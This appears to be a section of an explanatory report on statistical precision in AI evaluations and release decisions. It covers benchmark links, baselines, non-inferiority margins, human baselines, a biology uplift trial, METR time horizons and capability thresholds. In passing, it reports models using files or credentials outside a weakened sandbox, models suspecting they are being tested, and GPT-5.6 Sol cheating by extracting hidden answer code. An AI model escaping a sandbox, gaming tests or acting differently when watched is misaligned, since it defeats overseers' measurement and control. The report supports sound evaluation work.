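A score near 85% on 500 new items has a standard error of 1.6 points. If the threshold for those items is estimated through a link based on seven models, and the errors are independent, the total standard error rises to 2.2 points. This is about as imprecise as a result from 250 items with a known threshold. The easiest way to improve the link is to include models that score close to the threshold.

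The link between an old and a new version of an evaluation often rests on few models. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compares versions 1.0 and 1.1 of METR's Time Horizon measure, using the seven models with results on both. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. On a logarithmic scale, the slope of the new results against the old was 1.21 (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). Doubling the horizon on the old version therefore corresponded to multiplying it by about 2.3 on the new one, so adding the same correction to every model's log horizon would have been wrong.

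The choice of scale can matter as much as the data. For six models tested on both the knowledge test MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, Costa found that the slope relating the two sets of scores was 0.98 on a log-odds scale, which suggests a constant shift, but 1.31 on ordinary percentages. In comparisons with so few models, Costa could reliably detect only slopes that differed from 1 by at least about 25%. Detecting a 10% difference would take roughly 23 to 31 models if the scatter and the spread of scores stayed the same.

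Methods that put many benchmarks on one scale have similar limits. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses only average scores, so splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) links successive benchmarks through shared anchors. The standard errors of its capability estimates range from 0.033 to 3.337 across 782 models, so each linked score should come with its own interval.

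Linking errors also accumulate. After four replacements, each with an independent standard error of 1.6 points, the converted threshold has a standard error of 3.2 points. If the original threshold was based on what users need, evaluators can avoid this error by deciding again what score on the new set meets that need. They then need the link only to track progress over time.

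## How should a model be compared with an imprecise baseline?

Many release rules use a baseline instead of a fixed threshold. They require a new model to be no worse than the one in use, or less capable than human experts at a dangerous task. The baseline's score also has random error, which affects the comparison as much as error in the new model's score does.

### Why a small baseline test limits the comparison

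Suppose the old model answered 90% of 50 items correctly, and the new model answered 87% of 1,000 different items. The difference is −3 points. Because the two scores are independent, their variances add:

SE(difference) = √( SE(new)² + SE(old)² )

The standard errors are 1.1 points for the new model and 4.2 for the old one, which give a standard error of 4.4 for the difference. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −12 to +6 points, so the new model could be much worse than the old one or clearly better.

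Further testing of the new model barely helps. Another 450 items would reduce the half-width from 8.6 points to 8.5, and even an unlimited number would leave it at 8.3. Using those 450 items to test the old model instead would reduce it to 3.4.

With only 50 items, the normal approximation is also unreliable. A better interval, Newcombe's, combines the Wilson intervals of the two scores. If l and u are the lower and upper ends of each Wilson interval and D is the observed difference, the limits are

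lower = D − √( (p_new − l_new)² + (u_old − p_old)² )

upper = D + √( (u_new − p_new)² + (p_old − l_old)² )

This gives an interval of −9.1 to +8.5 points, which is about as wide as before but higher, because the old model's true score is more likely to be well below 90% than well above it.

### Testing both models on the same items

Now suppose the developer runs both models on the same 1,000 items. The old model scores 90% and the new one 87%. On 100 of the items, one model passes and the other fails. The old model passes 65 of these, and the new model passes the other 35.

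To get the standard error, score each item as the new model's result minus the old one's. The answer is +1 on 35 items, −1 on 65 and 0 on the rest. Its average is the difference D, and the average of its square is the disagreement rate q, here 10%. A variance is the average square minus the square of the average, so

SE(paired) = √( (q − D²) / n )

This gives a standard error of 1.0 point and an interval from about −5 to −1. The new model is almost certainly worse.

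McNemar's test, which *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses for such comparisons, counts only the items on which the two results differ. The statistic is (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c), where b is the number of items only the old model passed and c is the number only the new one passed. Here it is 8.4, and two equally good models would produce a value that large only about 0.4% of the time. The test can show that the models differ, but a release decision also requires the interval, which shows how large the difference might be.

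For scores that allow partial credit, Miller gives a more general formula:

SE(paired) = √( SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2 × SE(A) × SE(B) × correlation )

The correlation is positive when the same items tend to be hard for both models. Wang measured this on more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many benchmarks, the variance of a paired difference is about equal to the variance of one model's score. Pairing therefore removes about half the variance of the difference on these benchmarks.

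Averaging several trials per item can add to that gain. Wang estimates that on the 164 problems of HumanEval, two typical models must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with pairing and averaging.

Pairing can't remove the variation between trials. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Claude Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 flawed items in one run and 8 of 18 in the next, but the two runs gave the same verdict on only 11 items. Comparing two different models with one trial each mixes this variation with any real difference between them.

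### How many items a comparison needs

Miller's power formula for paired comparisons covers both kinds of variation:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × ( ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B ) / δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, and ω² is the variance, across items, of the gap between the models' chances of passing. σ_A² and σ_B² are the within-item variances, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of trials per item. For a two-sided 5% error and 80% power, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84.

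In Miller's example, δ is 3 points, ω² is 1/9 and there is no within-item variance, so the evaluation needs 969 items. But Miller assumes that the two models' scores are each spread evenly from 0 to 100% and have a correlation of 0.5, which makes ω² 1/12, so the correct number is 727. Miller's advice that new evaluations should have at least 1,000 items is still reasonable, because most models also have within-item variance.

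A "no worse than before" rule requires the evaluation to show that any loss is smaller than an allowed margin. For this rule, the developer replaces δ in the calculation with the distance between the true difference and the margin, and uses a one-sided z₁ of 1.645. The table assumes that both models have a true score of 90%, with one trial per item and 80% power.

| Margin | Different items for each model | Same items, results differ on 10% | Same items, results differ on 5% |
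|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 11,129 per model | 6,183 | 3,092 |
| 2 points | 2,783 per model | 1,546 | 773 |
| 3 points | 1,237 per model | 687 | 344 |

The number of test items needed depends heavily on how much better or worse the new model truly is than the baseline. With a margin of 2 points and 10% disagreement between the models, the comparison needs only 687 items if the new model is 1 point better, but about 6,200 if it is 1 point worse, even though that is still within the margin.

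### Dividing a test budget between two models

If the models have to be tested on different items, the interval is narrowest when

n_old / n_new = ( σ_old / σ_new ) × √( cost per item, new / cost per item, old )

where σ is the standard deviation of a single item's result. Models with similar scores and costs should get about equal numbers. The opening example used 1,050 trials, 50 on one model and 1,000 on the other. An even split would have given a half-width of 3.9 points instead of 8.6, and running both models on the same 525 items would have given 2.7.

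In a paired comparison both models attempt every item, so only the number of trials per item can differ. Minimising the last two terms of Miller's formula for a fixed budget gives the same kind of ratio:

K_old / K_new = ( σ_old / σ_new ) × √( cost per trial, new / cost per trial, old )

In this formula, σ is the square root of the within-item variance. If the two models are equally consistent but the new one costs four times as much per trial, the old one should get twice as many trials. As with a single model, extra trials soon bring little benefit.

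A developer that stores the old model's result on every item can compare several candidates with those results and run new trials only for the candidates. But every comparison then shares the same baseline error. If the old model scored low by chance in the stored run, every candidate looks better than it should.

### "No significant difference" does not mean "no worse"

Releasing a new model because the test found no significant decline from an imprecise baseline applies the lenient rule to a difference, and that rule is easier to pass with less data. For example, if the permitted loss is 2 points and the baseline scored 90% on 50 items, a new model that scores 79% on 1,000 items would pass the lenient rule with a one-sided 95% bound. It would need about 93% to pass the strict rule.

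Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) simulated this problem in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*. They tested a hypothetical new model on 32 subgroups with 512 items each. The model was 8 points better in 31 subgroups and 2.2 points worse in one, exceeding the permitted loss of 2 points. A rule that blocked only statistically significant harm released the model in 99.7% of trials. A rule that compared the observed difference with the limit released it in 41%, and one that required proof in every subgroup released it in 2.6%.

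Careless testing has a similar effect, because most errors make two systems look more alike. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of patients in a drug trial switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly concluding that the new drug is no worse can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. In an AI evaluation, grading mistakes reduce the observed gap, and so do items easy enough for every model to pass. If half the items are that easy, a 4-point loss on the other half appears as a 2-point loss overall.

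Drug regulators therefore ask whether a trial could have detected a difference, a property they call assay sensitivity. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) describes a trial that compares the new drug, the existing drug and a placebo as scientifically best. Doctors often can't justify giving patients a placebo when a treatment exists. An AI developer seldom has this problem, because running a weak model on test items harms nobody. The developer can include a third model known to be slightly worse than the old one. If the evaluation can't distinguish the old model from the worse one, a result of "no worse" for the new model means little.

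### What to do until the baseline is re-measured

The best remedy for an imprecise baseline is to test the old model again, but this may take weeks, or may be impossible because the provider has withdrawn the model. The table applies five interim options to the new model that scored 87% on 1,000 items, when the old model scored 90% on 50 items and the permitted loss is 2 points.

| Option | Result in the example | Main cost |
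|---|---|---|
| Hold the release | The old model stays in use | Users wait for any improvement, and the old model's faults remain |
| Use the less favourable end of the baseline interval | Fails; it would need to score about 94% | An equally good model almost never passes |
| Use an absolute threshold, such as 85% | Passes; the one-sided lower bound is just above 85% | Users may lose up to 5 points if the old model really was at 90% |
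| Pool earlier results, such as 135 correct out of another 150 | Inconclusive; the interval runs from −7.1 to +2.3 points | The earlier results may come from different conditions |
| Release provisionally, with an expiry date | A limited group uses the new model until the retest | That group may get a worse model |

Holding the release is the usual default under a strict rule. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping the exact old model available, so that a failed test has a clear consequence. In their own experiment, however, a strict rule blocked updates that were more accurate on average. They trained small models to recognise handwritten digits and required each update to lose no more than 3 points of accuracy on any digit. In one version, the rule rejected every update, although the updates averaged 95.4% to 95.7% accuracy, compared with 94.8% for the original. With about 36 test images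 per digit, the lower bound from Hoeffding's inequality is about 41 points below the observed difference, so no realistic improvement could have passed.

The cautious end of the baseline interval depends on what the rule protects against. For a useful skill, it is the upper end, because the old model may have been better than its score. The one-sided 95% upper bound for 45 correct out of 50 is 95.0%, so with a 2-point margin the evaluation must show that the new model's true score is above 93.0%. For a dangerous skill, where the new model must be no more capable than the old one, the cautious end is the lower one. Using the upper end could let a more dangerous model pass because the old model's score was imprecise.

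An absolute threshold requires no baseline and suits cases where the developer knows what users need. It does not protect people who rely on an old model that performs above the threshold. The developer must also set the threshold before seeing the new model's score.

Pooling works only if the earlier results come from the same model, tested on similar items in the same way. The developer must also include all such results. The US Food and Drug Administration warns in *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) that leaving out a study in which a drug did badly can make the drug's effect look too large. If the earlier results vary more than chance would explain, the interval should account for the extra variation.

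A provisional release makes sense when any harm would be small and reversible. The developer should state in advance who will get the new model, how it will retest the baseline, and when it will restore the old model if the retest is late or unfavourable. The rollback has to be automatic, because once people are using the new model there will be pressure to postpone it. Provisional release doesn't work if the developer publishes the model's weights, because they can't be recalled.

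### How drug regulators set the margin

Drug regulators have long experience with uncertain baselines. When an effective treatment exists for a deadly disease, giving some patients a placebo is unethical. Researchers compare the new drug with the existing one in a non-inferiority trial, which aims to show that the new drug is not worse by more than a set margin. They must infer from older trials how much better the existing drug is than a placebo.

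The FDA recommends the fixed-margin method for this:

1. Researchers pool the older placebo-controlled trials and calculate a 95% interval for the existing drug's effect.
2. They take the end of the interval nearest to zero as the assumed effect, called M1.
3. They decide how much of that effect patients can afford to lose. This smaller figure, M2, is the margin.
4. The new trial succeeds if its own 95% interval rules out a loss as large as M2.

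For example, pooled trials showed that streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots, lowered the death rate after a heart attack by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower bound of 2.1. Regulators decided that a new drug must keep at least half of the lower-bound benefit, so the trial of reteplase had to rule out a death rate 1.05 points higher than with streptokinase. It did, and the FDA approved the drug.

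The method discounts an uncertain effect because a wider interval gives a smaller M1. It is stricter than necessary if the older evidence still applies. Using the unfavourable end of each interval amounts to adding the standard errors, SE₁ + SE₂, when the correct combination is √(SE₁² + SE₂²). If the two standard errors are equal, the sum is 41% larger, and the chance of wrongly concluding that a useless drug works falls from 2.5% to about 0.3%.

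Statisticians disagree about whether that extra caution is useful. EFSPI, a European federation of pharmaceutical statisticians, argued in comments on a draft of the FDA guidance that the synthesis method, which combines the errors correctly, is more efficient. The FDA replied in effect that the extra strictness is useful because the existing drug may work less well today than in the old trials. The agency generally wants the fixed-margin method for showing that a new drug works at all, and accepts the synthesis method for showing that it keeps enough of the existing drug's benefit.

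An AI developer could use the fixed-margin method for a safeguard. Suppose old tests showed that a filter reduced harmful answers by 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 14 to 26. If a replacement must keep at least half of the benefit, it may let through at most 7 points more than the old filter, which is half of the interval's low end. This limit assumes that attacks haven't changed since the old tests, but a filter that stopped last year's attacks may stop few of this year's. Unlike a drug company, the developer can usually check by running the model without any filter, which is better than relying on the old estimate.

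It also matters whether the margin is a difference or a ratio. A 1-point increase in failures may be acceptable if the old model fails 20% of the time, but it doubles the failure rate if the old model fails 1% of the time. The FDA switched to a ratio for later clot-dissolving drugs because death rates were falling. For tenecteplase, the upper bound on the ratio of its death rate to the existing drug's had to be below 1.14, and in the trial it was 1.104.

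The European Medicines Agency's draft rejects choosing a margin to fit the testing budget and says that researchers should instead admit that they can't meet the expected standard. It also warns against relying on a percentage alone, because losing half of a very large benefit may be unacceptable. A wide margin can also let a worse model pass. In the paired test above, the new model was almost certainly worse than the old one, by 1 to 5 points, yet it would pass a "no worse" rule with a margin of 5.

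### Small permitted losses add up

If a rule allows each release to be 2 points worse than the one before, five releases can lose 10 points in total. Drug researchers call this "biocreep". The example below applies the release rules described earlier to five successive models, each exactly 2 points worse than the last.

| Rule for each release | Chance that all five pass |
|---|---|
| Strict, 95% bound | about 1 in 3 million |
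| Simple | 3% |
| Lenient, 95% bound | 77% |

A strict rule therefore makes the full 10-point loss very unlikely, but it still allows smaller losses. With 1,546 paired items and 10% disagreement, a model that is 1 point worse passes 34% of the time. If a developer submitted three such candidates for each release, with independent results, at least one would pass 72% of the time. Five releases that were each 1 point worse than the last would lose 5 points in total.

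Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated a series of updates to a medical classifier. Each update could be at most 5 points worse on sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) or specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears), and had to be better on at least one of them. The simulated developer submitted models that were each 2.5 points worse than the last on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which measure got worse. Both measures fell by 1.25 points with every two updates.

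Both measures ended well below their starting values when the policy compared each update only with the last approved model. Policies that compared each update with every earlier approved model limited the decline.

Comparing only with the original model is not enough either. In a second simulation, the submitted models improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The policy that used only the original model as its baseline performed worst, because it allowed the developer to lose all the later gains. The policy that used the last approved model had the best average performance.

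A release rule should therefore use at least two baselines: the model now in use and the best earlier release. Zhang and colleagues point out that the permitted error adds up over repeated releases, and they suggest a cumulative limit as another option, such as a total loss of 2 points across all releases.

*A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine drugs, similarly recommends tying the margin at least partly to the original placebo-controlled trials. For AI, this means keeping the reference model runnable and saving its settings and item-level results.

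### Baselines chosen for their scores

A baseline is often the model with the best score so far. Part of that score is usually luck that is unlikely to repeat. The best of the 32 equally good versions in the earlier example scored about 90%, but on new items it would average 85%, its true score. A new model with the same true score would look about 5 points worse if it were compared with the original 90%.

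Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If m is the average true score of the models under consideration, the best estimate of one model's true score is roughly

m + r × (observed score − m), where r = Var(true scores) / ( Var(true scores) + SE² )

Suppose the models' true scores average 85% with a standard deviation of 3 points, and one model scores 91% on 200 items. Then r is 0.59, and the model's true score is probably closer to 88.5%. With 1,000 items, r rises to 0.88 and the estimate rises to 90.3%.

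The model in use is nearly always a selected baseline, because the developer released it only after it passed a test. If a model's true score is 88% and it needs 179 correct answers out of 200 to pass, its passing scores average about 90.6%. An equally good successor would then seem 2.6 points worse on average.

A baseline chosen for a low score has the opposite effect and makes the new model look better than it is. This could happen if a developer tests several competing models and reports a comparison with the one that did unusually badly. In either case, the developer should test the chosen baseline again on new items and use only the second score.

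### Old scores under new conditions

Even a precise old score is a poor baseline if the evaluator has since changed the test. The earlier grader, which passed 95% of correct answers and 10% of incorrect ones, gives a model with a true score of 90% an expected score of 86.5%. A better grader that passes 98% of correct answers and 5% of incorrect ones gives the same model an expected score of 88.7%. If the first grader scored the old model and the second scores an equally good new model, the new model's expected score is 2.2 points higher.

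The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says that evaluators should always use the same scoring criteria and graders for every model they compare. If the grader has changed and the developer has saved the old model's answers, it can have the new grader mark them, which costs much less than a new run. If the prompts, tools or computing limits have changed, the developer has to run the old model again. In Anthropic's experiment, changing only the resource settings moved one Claude model's score by 6 points, which is larger than most margins.

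The International Network is less strict about prompts. If the aim is to find out what each model can do, each may need a different prompt to perform at its best. The evaluator should then spend similar effort on both models. A month of prompt tuning for the new model and none for the old one would exaggerate the improvement. For a dangerous skill, the greater risk is spending too little effort on the new model, which could make it look no more capable than its predecessor.

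If a full rerun of the old model is too expensive, the evaluator can rerun it on a random sample of the original items to check whether the stored results still hold. If the items have changed, the evaluator also has to link the old set to the new one.

### Human baselines

Developers also compare models with people, for example to see whether a model diagnoses patients as well as doctors do. As with human raters, the number of participants limits the precision of the comparison, however many questions each one answers. Suppose the participants' scores have a standard deviation of 12 points.

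| Participants | 95% half-width for the average person |
|---|---|
| 5 | 14.9 points |
| 10 | 8.6 points |
| 40 | 3.8 points |

If ten experts average 70% and a model scores 75%, the comparison is inconclusive even if the model's score is perfectly precise. Giving the model and the experts the same questions removes the error from the choice of questions, but not the error from the choice of experts. The same limit applies to control groups in biology trials.

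Repeated trials are also less useful with people. As Wang notes, people can't completely forget their earlier thoughts, so a second attempt at a question is not independent of the first. The evaluator needs to test more people instead, and experts in a narrow field may be hard to find.

"Human level" can mean the average participant, the best one or a group working together. The best score among ten experts is partly due to luck, so that expert will tend to score lower on a second test. A developer that wants to show its model is safe because it performs below expert level has a reason to prefer the top score, but using the average is more cautious because it is less likely to lead to an unsafe model being judged safe.

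The test conditions can matter as much as the number of people tested. Experts who have ten minutes per question and no internet access may score far below what they achieve at work. A baseline that is too low makes a medical model look better than it should. If the test measures a dangerous skill, the low baseline could lead the developer to hold back a model that is less capable than working experts.

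*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, calls for developers to publish the details readers need to judge a human baseline. These include the number of participants, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them, their scores, what resources they could use, and any differences between their test and the model's. A developer without a human baseline should explain why and provide another point of comparison. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports on leading models from spring 2025 with the full standard and found noticeable gaps in what developers reported.

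A release rule should treat a human result like any other imprecise baseline. To show that a medical model is at least as good as doctors, the developer should compare it with the upper end of the doctors' confidence interval or combine the uncertainty in both results. To show that a model is less capable than experts at a dangerous task, the developer should use the lower end of the experts' interval. If ten experts average 70%, with a one-sided 95% lower bound of about 63%, a model that scores 66% has not been shown to be below expert level.

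## How precise are the results on which AI developers now decide?

Automated tests can give developers very precise scores. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities in one test, compared with 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. If the vulnerabilities are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 8.3-point difference has a half-width of about 2.3 points, even without pairing the two models' results on each vulnerability.

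The other test used more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated computing environment). Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and the earlier Mythos 5.1 in 21%. The 0.2-point difference between the first two models is too small to rank them, given a margin of error of about 1.2 points, but both clearly did this less often than Mythos 5.1. The test's validity is less certain, because Mythos 5.2 and its public version, Fable 5.2, said they suspected they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

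Results that depend on people or on very long tasks are much less precise, and some of the most serious release decisions rely on them.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Developers have to judge whether their models help people with little training make biological weapons. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied a related question in a laboratory. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial, but no developer ran it to decide on a particular release.

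The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to two groups. The 76 in one group could use the internet, and the 77 in the other could also use the leading language models of mid-2025, without their safety filters. Over eight weeks, the participants used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that modelled the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

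The researchers used simulations to plan the size of the trial. They expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core tasks. With about 75 people per group, a one-sided test at the 5% level would have a 90% chance of detecting that difference. In a companion study, experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% for the internet group and 27% for the model group, which would have lowered the chance of detection to about 75%.

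Both forecasts were far too high. Five people in the internet group (6.6%) and four in the model group (5.2%) completed the core tasks. The model group's rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the completion rate by about three-quarters or multiplied it by about 2.6.

The internet group had five completions, so the model group would have needed 13 for a statistically significant result. Hong and colleagues call the trial underpowered, calculating that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

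Whether this interval is narrow enough depends on how we measure the effect. In percentage points, Newcombe's method gives an interval from −9.9 to +6.9, which rules out the 21.6-point increase the researchers had planned to detect. In that sense, their conclusion that the models did not substantially increase completion is fair. But the interval also includes an increase of 6.6 points, which would double the number of novices who succeed, and that could matter a great deal for a skill that could lead to mass deaths.

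A developer that released a model because this trial found no significant difference would be using the lenient rule. Under the strict rule, the developer would first name the largest increase it could accept and then show that the true increase is smaller. Hong and colleagues note that experts have not agreed on how much help to a novice would be meaningful. The trial's interval would meet the strict rule if the limit were a threefold increase, but not if it were a doubling.

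A trial would have to be much larger to have a better chance of settling the question. If 6.6% of novices succeed without a model, a trial needs about 250 people per group to have 80% power to detect a doubling of that rate. Showing that a model adds less than 6.6 percentage points takes about 175 people per group if the model has no effect, and more if it helps a little.

The researchers also analyzed the individual tasks, where more people succeeded. A Bayesian analysis of all five tasks combined estimated that the models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability that the effect was positive. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the model group than in the other group.

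The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the model group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded (p = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). These results need caution because the researchers chose the combined analysis after seeing how few people had finished and did not adjust for testing several tasks, and because leaving out people who dropped out can make the groups less comparable. Still, most of the secondary evidence suggests that using a model helped modestly, so the trial is weaker evidence of safety than its main result implies.

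The trial is also a poor guide to today's models. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate, because both the models and people's skill at using them keep improving.

### Expert exercises and the threshold for novel weapons

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make known weapons. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the rare specialists a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel weapon. Anthropic already treats its leading models as having reached CB-1 because it can't confidently rule this out. For each new model, it therefore has to decide whether the model has reached CB-2, and the evidence comes largely from small groups of experts.

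In a test of Mythos 5.2, participants had 16 hours to work on a research scenario about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of 16 participants said that they could not have completed the task in time without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the rare-earth scenario. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes these results from Anthropic's system card, the document that a developer publishes about a new model's capabilities and risks.

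The 95% Wilson intervals for these shares run from 57% to 93% and from 64% to 97%. They are probably somewhat too narrow, because participants worked in teams and teammates are likely to have similar opinions. Even so, the exercise shows fairly clearly that most participants found the model indispensable.

That doesn't show whether the model can replace a world-leading specialist. The feasibility scores are more relevant to that question, and graders have never given a report in these exercises more than 3 out of 10. The precision of this result depends more on the number of teams than on the number of people. For example, if eight teams attempted a scenario and none produced a feasible plan, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the share of similar teams that would succeed would be 31%.

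Graders also estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. The increase combines any real improvement in the model with differences in graders' opinions and in the teams' skill.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2. According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes, the company found the model very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but objects that nobody knows what higher number would have changed it, or whether 30 working days would have been enough when 15 were not. Without knowing that, outsiders can't tell whether the result was close to the threshold or far below it.

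Anthropic had explained similar reasoning in more detail two months earlier, in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1. It gave four reasons for judging that the model had not reached CB-2: the model had few novel ideas, showed poor strategic judgement, estimated technical quantities badly and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. Anthropic held this judgement "with some uncertainty" and restricted access to some biology research capabilities anyway, which reduces the harm if the judgement is wrong.

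One of the exercises behind that judgement was too small to show a difference between specialists and generalists. Five teams, two with specialists in plant disease and three with only general microbiologists, each developed a strategy against an engineered crop disease. The graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and Anthropic concluded that generalists with the model largely overcame their lack of expertise.

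Two specialist teams and three generalist teams can share the five places in only ten ways, so chance alone would put both specialist teams on top one time in ten. Even that ranking could not have shown at the 5% level that specialists did better. The exercise's result is consistent with the worrying conclusion that the model makes up for missing expertise, but also with specialists keeping a large advantage.

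Experts also rated how much Mythos 5.1 had helped them, on a scale from 0 (no more than textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). Two chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. The biology experts' median rating was 2. No expert has given any Claude model a 4. If three randomly sampled experts all rate a model below 4, the share of similar experts who would give it a 4 could still be as high as 63% (the one-sided 95% upper bound). With ten experts, the bound would be 26%.

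### How METR calculates time horizons

The time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR uses it to judge how much work a model can do without human help. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how its evaluators calculate it:

1. They estimate how long each task takes a human expert, in most cases by paying people to do it.
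2. They run the model six times on every task.
3. They fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the task's human time.
4. They read off the time at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / ( 1 + (t/h)^β )

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

The evaluators use the bootstrap to get a 95% interval. They draw random samples of task families, tasks and runs from their data, refit the curve to each sample, and take the middle 95% of the resulting horizons as the interval. Drawing whole families accounts for the similarity between related tasks.

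*You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* explains that the width of the interval depends mainly on tasks near the model's limit. The information that one run gives about h is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the model's chance of passing the task. This is 0.25 for a task the model passes half the time and 0.0475 for one it passes 95% of the time, so a run on the first task is about five times as informative. Hundreds of easy tasks therefore add little. If the model also solves most of the hardest tasks, very few results limit how high its horizon could be, and the upper end of the interval rises steeply.

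METR's current set has 228 tasks, of which 31 take people eight hours or more. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five take 16 hours or more. The table shows how the intervals changed as models approached that limit.

| Model | Time horizon | 95% interval | Upper end ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 2.0 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | 2.2 |
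| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating attempts left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 161 |

The first three rows come from METR's (2026) update, which enlarged its task set, and the Opus 4.6 figures come from Lee's (2026) *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. The intervals easily separate GPT-4 from later models, but they don't show whether Opus 4.5 has a longer horizon than GPT-5. METR (2026) explains in a staff note on the measure's limits that comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks.

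Adding long tasks makes the estimates more precise. When METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Timing such a task takes a person at least a working day, and METR had human timings for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. It now labels any horizon above 16 hours unreliable.

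The intervals also leave out some errors. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) suggests that correcting for inaccuracies in the times recorded for humans might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though the right figure could be anywhere from 0 to 60%. Changing the task set can also move a model's horizon outside its earlier interval. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 8.5 minutes on the old set, with an interval from 4.0 to 16.1 minutes, but its horizon on the new set is 3.6 minutes.

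### One model, three time horizons

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, partly to determine whether it had reached the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. The evaluators found that the model cheated more often than any public model they had tested with the same agent program. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

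How METR (2026) scored cheating affected the result more than sampling error did. METR got a horizon of 11.3 hours when it counted every cheating attempt as a failure, as it normally does. It got 71 hours when it left those attempts out and more than 270 when it counted them as successes. The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, while the upper end of the standard interval is eight times its lower end.

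METR did not treat any of these figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not at the Critical level, because other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. That argument is reasonable, but it means METR did not decide the question from the measured time horizon. Even a precise measurement would not have been enough on its own unless someone had first said what time horizon corresponds to the Critical level.

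### A speed-up of 1.88 against a limit of 2

One of Anthropic's thresholds is numerical. It is met if AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's own AI progress. Anthropic measures progress with an index that combines many benchmarks, and compares the index's recent growth rate with its earlier rate.

The Mythos 5.2 system card gives an estimate of 1.88 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28. When Anthropic refitted the data 100 times, 32 of the results were 2 or higher, but the company still judged that the model had not crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz objects that nobody can be confident from these figures that the speed-up is below 2.

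This result would fail the strict rule for a dangerous capability, which requires the upper bound to be below 2. If the refits mean roughly a 32% chance that the true figure is at least 2, then by the formula given earlier, treating the model as below the threshold is the better choice only if a wrongful "not crossed" is at most about twice as bad as a wrongful "crossed". Few people would set the ratio that low for a risk this serious.

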